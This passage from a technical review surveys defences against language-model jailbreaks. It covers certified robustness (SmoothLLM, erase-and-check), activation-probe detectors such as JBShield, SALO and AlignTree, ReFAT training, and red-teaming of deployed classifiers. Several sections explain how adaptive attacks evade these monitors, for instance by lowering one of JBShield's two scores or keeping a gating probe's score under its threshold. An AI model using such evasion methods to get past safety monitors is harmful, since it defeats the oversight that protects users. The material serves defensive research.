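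*Certifying Robustness Large Language Models via Discrete-Continuous Randomized Smoothing* (2026) describes a method that keeps a random subset of tokens and adds random noise to their embeddings, the vectors that represent them at the model's input. Its certificate depends on both how many tokens changed and how far their embeddings moved. Replacing a token with one that has a similar embedding can therefore count as a smaller edit than replacing it with an unrelated token.

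The same method handles suffixes by adding dummy tokens to the prompt beforehand and treating the suffix as a replacement for them. This padding lets the proof apply to a suffix but does not make the edit any smaller. In the simpler scheme that only hides tokens, padding an 80-token request with 20 dummy tokens gives N = 100 and r = 20, the same case that was impossible with ten tokens kept.

### SmoothLLM and its certificate

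SmoothLLM (Robey et al., 2023) randomly changes characters in several copies of a prompt. The model answers each copy, a judge decides which answers are harmful, and the system returns an answer that agrees with the majority. Changing a few characters can often stop an optimised suffix from working.

Unlike the others, its certificate depends on an assumption about the attack. The assumption, called k-instability, is that an adversarial suffix always fails once at least k of its characters have changed. If so, the developer can calculate how often random changes will hit k or more characters of the suffix, and then how often the vote will come out right.

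Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on Llama 2 and Vicuna, both with 7 billion parameters. Attack success fell gradually as they changed more characters, instead of dropping to zero. For one kind of change on Llama 2, they fitted the curve

attack success = 0.292e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

The curve never falls below 1.3%, so according to this fit no value of k makes the assumption true.

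They propose the weaker assumption that the attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε once k characters have changed. In their example, the prompt has 240 characters, including a 100-character suffix, and the system changes 24 characters at random in each copy. They set k = 6 and ε = 0.05. About 98% of random changes hit at least six characters of the suffix, so each copy stops the attack with probability at least 0.95 × 0.98, or about 0.93. A majority vote of three copies would then stop the attack about 98.5% of the time.

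This calculation needs ε to hold for each suffix separately, but Kumarappan and Mehrotra estimate it from average attack success. An average of 5% could mean that every suffix survives 5% of random changes, and voting would then work well. It could also mean that 5% of suffixes survive every change, and then no number of copies would raise the defense's success rate above 95%. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also assume that the attacker doesn't adapt the suffix to the random changes.

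A developer could apply SmoothLLM's approach to a linear detector by running it on several altered copies of a prompt and flagging the prompt if most copies are flagged. But the alterations are typing errors, and in David and colleagues' tests even a few such errors made a linear probe miss more harmful prompts. The developer would probably have to train the detector on altered text first.

### Guarantees for typical edits

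Many applications mainly need to handle ordinary variation, such as typos and formatting changes. A developer can sample such edits, measure how much they change the detector's score, and use this to estimate how often they will change its decision.

*Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues, 2026) derives guarantees of this kind from a prompt's distance to a decision boundary. Suppose a linear detector with ‖w‖ = 1 flags a prompt with margin m, and random edits change the prompt's score by μ on average, with a standard deviation of σ. The aim is to show that at most a fraction φ of these edits will remove the flag.

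Chebyshev's inequality says that a random quantity is at least t away from its average with probability no greater than σ²/t². An edit can remove the flag only if its effect is at least m + μ below average, so a sufficient condition is

m + μ > σ / √φ

With φ = 0.1, the average score after an edit must be at least 3.2 standard deviations above the threshold. For example, if a prompt has a margin of 5 and edits lower its score by 1 on average with a standard deviation of 1, then m + μ = 4, and at least 90% of edits leave the flag in place. To guarantee that 99.9% of edits do so, the average would have to be 31.6 standard deviations above the threshold.

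Hoeffding's inequality uses the range of possible changes instead of the standard deviation. If the range has width 2c, the condition in its simplest form is

m + μ ≥ c√(2 ln(1/φ))

With φ = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 2.1c, which is more than the biggest fall in the range. A margin larger than that fall would already cover every edit in the range, so a developer who knows the range gains nothing from Hoeffding's inequality here.

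Zhou and colleagues tested both conditions on nine classification tasks, with 200 examples per task and 200 edits per example. The edits changed formatting or inserted typos, markup and invisible characters. They also tried correcting the models' scores by subtracting the shift they predicted an edit would cause. The table shows the average share of examples for which they could guarantee a correct answer on at least 90% of edits.

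| Model | Edits | Chebyshev | Hoeffding | Chebyshev, corrected | Hoeffding, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Format | 7.9% | 0% | 17.4% | 6.9% |
| Olmo 3 7B | Format | 8.9% | 3.9% | 36.4% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | Format | 9.4% | 0% | 55.7% | 27.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Text | 20.7% | 4.8% | 29.5% | 6.2% |
| Olmo 3 7B | Text | 8.8% | 2.7% | 13.5% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | Text | 32.4% | 12.4% | 63.8% | 31.0% |

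The correction helped because edits often shifted scores in the same direction, but it usually made the models somewhat less accurate on unedited prompts. For examples that met the conditions, accuracy on new edits was close to 100%, so the guarantees were correct but conservative.

Counting a detector's decisions on sampled edits can give a stronger guarantee than the margin conditions. If the detector flags all 200 sampled edits of a prompt, a standard confidence interval gives 95% confidence that it would flag at least 98.5% of edits from the same source. The margin conditions are more useful when a developer has reliable estimates of μ and σ from other prompts and wants to avoid sampling edits for each new prompt.

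None of these guarantees holds against an attacker, because an attacker doesn't choose edits at random. If 10% of edits remove the flag, someone who tries seven random ones has a better than even chance of finding one that works. A deliberate search can also find strings that random typos would almost never produce, and that therefore barely affect μ or σ. Zhou and colleagues state that their edits are not adversarial.

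Randomised smoothing and the sampled-margin method both use random samples, but only randomised smoothing's guarantee covers attackers. In randomised smoothing, the defender adds the randomness after the attacker has chosen an edit, and the proof allows for the worst possible edit. In the sampled-margin method, the randomness is a model of what users do, so the guarantee depends on how accurate that model is.

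### Does a certificate make a system secure?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, argue that certificates can give a false sense of security. A certified decision can be wrong, and a certificate doesn't show whether someone has already tampered with the input. For example, an attacker could add a suffix that makes a smoothed detector pass a harmful prompt. The system might then certify that further small edits won't change that decision.

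This objection is weaker against erase-and-check, which guarantees only that flagged prompts stay flagged. It never certifies a prompt as safe, so an attacker can't obtain a misleading certificate for a prompt that got past the filter.

Cullen and colleagues also point out that attackers can choose edits outside the certified set. In their image examples, a guarantee for small pixel changes may not cover a rotation. For prompts, a certificate for suffixes doesn't cover a persona template or a paraphrase. Erase-and-check would have given Bosco and Srinivasan's RWKV-6 detector a perfect certified detection rate against suffixes, even though the detector failed completely on the persona template.

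Certificates can even help attackers, who can use a certified radius to see which edits are not worth trying. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

Cullen and colleagues accept that a narrow guarantee still rules out the attacks it covers. But they worry that developers who believe they have a guarantee may neglect other defences, and that people without technical training may think it covers more than it does.

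The reply is stronger for language models because defences without guarantees have done so badly. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) found that most of the deterministic defences they attacked with full access to the model had nearly 0% robustness. Ruling out all suffixes up to a stated length is therefore a real gain, provided that the extra false alarms are acceptable. The best way to address the concern about misunderstanding is to publish the covered edits, the share of harmful prompts certified and the false positive rate together. For example, erase-and-check with Llama 2 covers suffixes of up to 20 tokens, certifies 92% of harmful prompts and has a false positive rate of about 3% on short, plainly harmless prompts.

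## How do detectors fare against attackers who adapt?

Known certificates cover only a few kinds of edit. For paraphrases, personas and most other edits, developers have to attack the detector and count how often it fails. Many of these tests use attacks recorded earlier, often before the detector existed. Adaptive attackers may succeed far more often than recorded attacks do.

### Why recorded attacks make a detector look safer

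The people who wrote the recorded attacks wanted a harmful answer from the model and usually had no reason to lower a detector's score. The detection rate on these attacks is therefore an average over prompts that weren't chosen to fool the detector. An adaptive attacker needs only one prompt that works, so the attacker's chances depend on the largest drop in score that an edit can cause, not the average.

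An attacker can make many attempts, and one who can compute the detector's score learns from each attempt which edits lower it. In Bosco and Srinivasan's pooling test, text tailored to their mean-pooled detector cut its detection rate from 100% to 0%.

Even a test with an active attacker can mislead if the attack is weak. Alfano and colleagues tried two automated attack methods on the same model, with the same defences and the same 100 harmful cybersecurity goals. With up to 256 queries per goal, one method succeeded on 54 goals and the other on 84. The stronger method therefore succeeded on at least 30 of the 46 goals where the weaker one failed.

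### JBShield: from 0% to 53.4%

JBShield is a jailbreak detector that computes two scores from the last token's activation. One score uses a "toxic" direction, which separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. The other uses a "jailbreak" direction, which separates jailbreaks from plainly worded harmful prompts. JBShield flags a prompt only if both scores pass their thresholds.

On Llama 3 8B, the JBShield paper reported 0% attack success for optimised suffixes, including suffixes adapted to the detector. Derya and Sunar (2026) built a stronger adaptive attack in *Revisiting JBShield*. Its success rate averaged 46.2% over five configurations and reached 53.4% in the best one. These rates count only the requests for which the search produced a candidate prompt. In the best configuration, the search produced one for 88 of 100 requests, so about 47 of the 100 got a harmful answer.

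The 53.4% figure understates how badly JBShield failed. One of its two scores passed the threshold on every candidate prompt, but the other passed on at most 1.1% of them, so JBShield flagged almost none. Most of the unsuccessful attacks failed because the model did not give a harmful answer, rather than because JBShield caught them.

Requiring both scores to pass their thresholds reduces false alarms. If each score passes on 5% of harmless prompts, independently of the other, both pass on only 0.25%. But the same rule lets an attacker evade the detector by lowering either score. A detector that fired when either score passed would force the attacker to lower both, but would flag 9.75% of harmless prompts.

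Recalibrating JBShield did not stop the attack. When Derya and Sunar repeated it with 10 to 50 calibration prompts of each type, it succeeded 43.6% to 64.1% of the time. JBShield can also steer the model towards safe answers, and the attack succeeded against that version 23.5% to 30.7% of the time in the five main configurations.

### A 15-number profile

Derya and Sunar's replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification, compares activations with the refusal direction in several places. At layers 18, 25 and 32, and at each of the last five tokens, it computes

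f(l, p) = cos(r_l, h_l,p)

where r_l is the refusal direction at layer l and h_l,p is the activation at layer l and token p. Three layers and five tokens give 15 numbers, which together form the prompt's profile f.

To learn what normal profiles look like, they used 100 harmless and 100 harmful prompts, with no jailbreaks. For each group they computed the mean profile μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each number varies and which numbers vary together. The Mahalanobis distance from a profile to a group is

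d(f) = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

This distance is large when a profile differs from the mean in a way that is unusual for the group. Suppose a profile had only two numbers, one from a middle layer and one from a late layer. Let a and b be their differences from the mean, measured in standard deviations, and let ρ be the correlation between them. The formula becomes

d² = (a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²)

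With ρ = 0.9, a prompt one standard deviation above the mean at both layers has a distance of about 1.0, while a prompt one standard deviation above at one layer and one below at the other has a distance of about 4.5. Neither prompt is unusual at either layer alone, but the second departs from the usual correlation between layers.

The detector computes the distance to both groups and uses the smaller one as its score:

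M = min(d to harmless group, d to harmful group)

The detector flags a prompt if M exceeds the 95th percentile of the calibration scores, so it flags prompts that resemble neither group. A plainly worded harmful request resembles the harmful group and usually passes, so the system relies on the model or another detector to refuse it. The score is also no longer linear, although each of its 15 inputs is a projection divided by the activation's length.

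The detector had an AUROC of 0.99 on 164 prompts from the attack on JBShield. It flagged all of them at a 5% false positive rate and 81% at a 1% rate. The harmless test prompts were everyday instructions from Alpaca. Unusual but harmless text may also resemble neither group, so the false positive rate could be higher on such text.

Derya and Sunar compared both detectors on nine published attack methods, with 50 prompts each. The table gives the average detection rate, the two methods on which the new detector did worst, and the result on the attack adapted to JBShield.

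| Attack prompts | JBShield | 15-number profile |
|---|---|---|
| Nine published methods, average | 95% | 90% |
| AutoDAN (automatically evolved jailbreak text) | 97% | 72% |
| PAIR (rewriting by another language model) | 77% | 58% |
| Attack adapted to JBShield | About 0% | 100% |

A developer who looked only at the published methods would have chosen JBShield. Part of its advantage came from being calibrated on 30 examples of each attack method, whereas the new detector used no attack examples. The last row favours the new detector because the attack targeted JBShield.

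For a fairer test, Derya and Sunar ran two more attacks with full knowledge of the new detector. The stronger one succeeded 7% of the time, about an eighth as often as the attack on JBShield, and needed 13 times as much computation. Each success therefore took roughly 100 times as much computation.

### Does consistency across layers explain the result?

For ordinary prompts, the cosines usually stayed on the same side, harmless or harmful, at all three layers. The prompts that defeated JBShield fell between the two groups at layer 18 but moved back towards the harmful group by layer 32. A prompt fitted to one layer can therefore look abnormal at another, because the layers in between transform its activation in ways the attack didn't control.

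The attacker's two goals, stopping the model from refusing and making the profile look normal, may conflict. Jailbreaking the model tends to change activations along the refusal direction, and the profile measures those changes. In the adaptive tests, the attacks stopped the model from refusing about 95% of the time but rarely made the profile look normal as well.

A detector that checks more numbers is not necessarily hard to evade. Derya and Sunar point out that Bailey and colleagues had already defeated detectors that applied Mahalanobis distance to raw activations, which contain thousands of numbers. Those attackers could change the model's input vectors directly, which is easier than finding text with the same effect. Nobody has yet tried that kind of attack on the 15-number profile.

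The 7% figure is also uncertain because it comes from 100 requests to one model, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 14%. Successful attacks finished in about a third of the average search time, while most of the others ran until the search limit. Derya and Sunar infer from this that the remaining requests are inherently hard to disguise. But a search method that gets stuck would produce the same pattern, and a better one might succeed on more requests. JBShield's 0% also came partly from an adaptive test, but a stronger attack later succeeded.

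An attacker may not need a suffix. The detector missed 42% of the PAIR prompts, even though nobody had adapted them to evade it. Derya and Sunar explain that such fluent rewrites have profiles close to those of harmless prompts. The 7% is therefore an estimate for one family of attacks rather than for the best available attack.

### Reading activations earlier in the prompt

A suffix can't change the activations of the request before it, so a detector can look for evidence there. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, first located where in a prompt the refusal signal is strongest. Using 40 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts that differed only in a key word, they copied activations from the harmful prompt into the run on the harmless one, a few layers at a time, and checked whether the model then refused.

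The effect of copying activations was strongest in the middle layers at the tokens just after the harmful word. In a larger test on Llama 3.2 3B, copying the activations at the token after the harmful word caused refusal in more than 60% of cases at the best layers, compared with about 30% at the last token. Like steering, this test shows which activations can cause refusal, but not which ones best separate prompts.

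The SALO detector reads every token's activations at about 11 neighbouring layers. Small learned filters detect patterns that span three layers and two, three or five tokens. SALO takes each filter's largest output anywhere in the prompt and computes a weighted sum of these maxima. The filters make it nonlinear, and it has up to 20 million parameters, far more than a linear probe.

Hu and colleagues trained SALO on about 5,500 prompts after removing the ones labelled as jailbreaks. They set every detector's threshold to flag 10% of XSTest's safe questions. The table shows what share of the prompts with optimised suffixes each detector caught.

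| Detector | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal direction at the last token | 0% | 0.4% | – |
| Linear probe | 82.9% | 64.2% | 71.0% |
| SALO | 88.3% | 85.4% | 96.5% |

Suffixes had less effect than the first row suggests. At the same threshold, the refusal-direction detector caught only 50.4% of plain harmful prompts on Qwen and 13.3% on Llama, so it missed many requests even without a suffix. The comparison with the linear probe is more informative because the probe caught at least 93% of plain prompts on all three models.

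The pooling method also affects how well detectors catch these attacks. When Hu and colleagues replaced the maximum with an average in the Llama version, detection of AutoDAN prompts fell from 100% to zero, even after they reset the threshold.

Taking the maximum token score guarantees that appended text can't lower a prompt's score, but SALO has no such guarantee. Appended text can't lower the maximum of any SALO filter, apart from small effects where the text joins the prompt, but it can raise one. If that filter has a negative weight in the final sum, the prompt's score falls.

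In an adaptive test on 70 prompts, SALO's detection rate on Qwen was 98.6% with ordinary suffixes and 84.3% with suffixes fitted to SALO, which let 11 prompts get past the detector. Only one of these 11 produced an answer that Hu and colleagues counted as harmful, and they describe that request as borderline. The others tended to lose their original meaning. They conclude that an attacker can't hide the signal without removing the harmful request.

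This conclusion is too strong for the evidence. The ordinary suffixes got harmful answers only 25.7% of the time even when detection was ignored, which suggests that the search was weak. Hu and colleagues also tried only one version of the adaptive attack, and its one success in 70 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 8%. SALO also depends on the model recognising the harm, so it may miss encoded requests that the model fails to interpret.

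### Combining linear and nonlinear signals

A developer can also keep the linear score and add other signals. *AlignTree* (Goren, Katz and Wolf, 2026) uses the last token's projection on the refusal direction at every layer, along with the outputs of nonlinear classifiers that read individual layers and tokens. For a 32-layer model, it trains 256 of these classifiers and keeps the best 16. A random forest, which combines many small decision trees, then turns the 32 projections and 16 outputs into one score.

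The table shows attack success on two sets of prompts that were not used in training. The first number in each cell is for requests for malicious code, and the second is for prompts that tell the model to ignore its instructions.

| Signals | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 91% / 50% | 9% / 43% | 24% / 50% |
| Refusal direction only | 89% / 52% | 5% / 44% | 21% / 54% |
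| Refusal direction and linear classifiers | 61% / 43% | 7% / 18% | 8% / 29% |
| Refusal direction and nonlinear classifiers | 4% / 41% | 5% / 18% | 10% / 40% |

The refusal direction alone stopped few of these attacks, even with a projection from every layer. Adding more signals usually helped. The nonlinear version did much better than the linear one for malicious code on Qwen, but worse on Gemma.

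AlignTree also reduced the success rate of PAIR attacks, from 51% to 6% on Qwen and from 36% to 10% on Gemma. But its training data included other PAIR attacks, so these results are weak evidence of how well it would stop unfamiliar methods. AlignTree almost never caused extra refusals on the harmless test sets, but these contained commonsense and science questions, which are easy to tell apart from harmful requests.

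*AlignTree* (2025), a preprint, reports 0% attack success on three models in a test that Goren and colleagues call adaptive. The test had only 39 prompts, and the attack succeeded on only four or five of them without a defence. The attack's search also seems to have targeted the model's refusals, not AlignTree's score. If so, this is weaker evidence than the adaptive tests of SALO and the 15-number profile, in which the attacker used the detector's score.

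### Training the model to resist

The detectors described so far reduce the share of harmful prompts that go unflagged. A developer can also reduce the share of those prompts that the model answers, which is a₀ in the accounting formula for gates. Yu, Do and colleagues (2025) do this in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* by training the model to refuse even when its usual refusal signal is missing.

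Yu and colleagues first compared successful jailbreaks with the original requests in three models. Four attack methods each moved activations against the refusal direction on average. When they reset the component along that direction to its usual value for harmful requests, the attacks became much less effective.

Their method, ReFAT, simulates this effect during training:

1. Every four training steps, compute the refusal direction at each layer from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests.
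2. On a random share of harmful requests, remove the direction from the model's activations.
3. Train the model to refuse these requests anyway, and to keep answering harmless ones.

The training set had 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless requests, plus 150 harmless questions with alarming wording. After training, the model runs normally, with nothing removed. The table shows attack success before and after ReFAT.

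| Attack | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.4% → 7.6% | 41.1% → 5.8% | 28.7% → 5.2% |
| Optimised suffixes | 27.1% → 13.3% | 63.5% → 16.6% | 61.4% → 11.6% |
| Rewriting by another model | 29.9% → 11.5% | 69.7% → 21.8% | 38.4% → 8.8% |
| Human-written templates | 7.1% → 5.5% | 72.9% → 6.5% | 26.2% → 9.9% |
| Removing the refusal direction | 53.3% → 10.4% | 85.6% → 21.1% | 92.8% → 18.8% |

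After ordinary refusal training on the same data, optimised suffixes still succeeded 28.3%, 57.5% and 54.7% of the time, so removing the direction accounts for most of the improvement. Other abilities suffered little. Accuracy on a general knowledge test changed by less than one percentage point, although Mistral answered 88.4% of harmless questions that sound alarming instead of 92.4%.

On Llama, two methods that search during training for harmful changes to the model's inputs or activations did slightly better than ReFAT against suffixes, but they needed about ten times as many passes through the model. A third method, which generates suffixes during training, needed about 1,700 times as many passes as ReFAT.

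Removing one refusal direction doesn't simulate every attack, since some suffixes still worked on the retrained Llama model. These suffixes often made it answer in another language or in very informal English. Yu and colleagues had computed the refusal direction from ordinary English instructions, and they suggest using more varied language.

A detector and ReFAT should complement each other. If an attack using optimised suffixes evaded the detector on every prompt, it would succeed against Mistral 16.6% of the time with ReFAT, compared with 63.5% without it. Both rates would be lower if evading the detector made the attack less effective. The developer would have to refit the detector after ReFAT training, since retraining can rotate the direction the detector uses.

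### Live attacks on a deployed system

Production systems have faced human attackers who could change tactics. *Constitutional Classifiers++* combines a linear probe on the protected model with a separate language model trained as a classifier. In tests on recorded jailbreak exchanges, the researchers set each detector to refuse 0.1% of conversations in a public collection of chats. The best probe, which read all layers, had an attack success rate of about 1.4%. Combining it with the separate classifier gave a lower rate than either alone or two separate classifiers combined.

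The probe probably helped because it made different mistakes. Its scores were less correlated with those of the separate classifier than the scores of two separate classifiers were with each other. In production, the system combines them as

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The separate classifier runs only when the probe's score passes a first threshold, so an attacker can avoid it by keeping the score below that threshold, much as an attacker could defeat JBShield by lowering one score. The system reduces this risk by setting the first threshold low. The attacker also has to keep the score below it throughout both the prompt and the answer.

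Human testers spent about 1,736 hours attacking the production system and made roughly 198,000 attempts. They looked for a single strategy that would work on eight target questions about weapons. No strategy worked on all eight, but the testers found one that the researchers counted as a high-risk vulnerability because it produced sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the questions.

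| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 |
| Single classifier that reads prompt and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 |
| Two separate classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 |
| Probe, then probe and separate classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 |

The probe-based system had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities, but one vulnerability is too few to show that it is more robust than the others. The 95% confidence interval for its rate runs from almost zero to 0.028 per 1,000 attempts, which includes the rates of all three other systems. The protected models and some of the questions also differed. Its efficiency gain is much clearer, since it used 3.5% as much computation as the previous generation.

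These testers could adapt after each failure, but nothing suggests that they had the model's weights or the probe's scores. Their results therefore don't show how the probe would fare against the kind of search that defeated JBShield. Experts outside the main testing programme did find strategies that worked across the target questions against the system with two separate classifiers, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools. Kramár and colleagues also included adaptive attacks in their tests of Gemini probes, and concluded that broad generalisation requires both varied training data and a suitable design.

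### A replay at Reflection AI

Alfano and colleagues at Reflection AI built the Iris Cyber Probe to detect cyber misuse of the company's model Beam. At each token, the probe takes the activation entering one middle layer and compresses it from 5,120 numbers to 64, then updates a running memory of the conversation and produces a score. The probe is nonlinear and has about 350,000 parameters.

Alfano and colleagues tested the probe on attacks by Shade, an automated agent from the security company Gray Swan that changes its approach as it attacks a model. Without the probe, 8.27% of Shade's attempts succeeded against Beam. They replayed the successful attempts and still counted as successes only those that the probe had not flagged by the end of the harmful response. This lowered the estimated success rate to 0.56%, so the probe flagged about 93% of the successful attacks, most of them before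 the answer began.

Shade had adapted to Beam but not to the probe. It made all its attempts before the probe was in place and received no feedback from it, as Alfano and colleagues state. The replay therefore measures how well the probe catches existing attacks. If the probe had been running, Shade could have tried something else after each blocked attempt.

Some attacks still worked even without further adaptation. Shade had pursued 88 kinds of harmful behaviour and succeeded at least once on 77. In the replay, the probe missed at least one successful attack for 16 of those 77. The success rate per attempt fell by 93%, but the number of behaviours with a working attack fell by only 79%. The second figure matters more to an attacker who can make many attempts.

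The result also depends on a fairly loose threshold, which allowed false alarms in up to 5% of benign validation sessions. On a separate test set, the probe caught 94.1% of harmful sessions at this threshold but only 80.2% at one that limited false alarms to 1%. A stricter threshold would probably also miss more of Shade's attacks.
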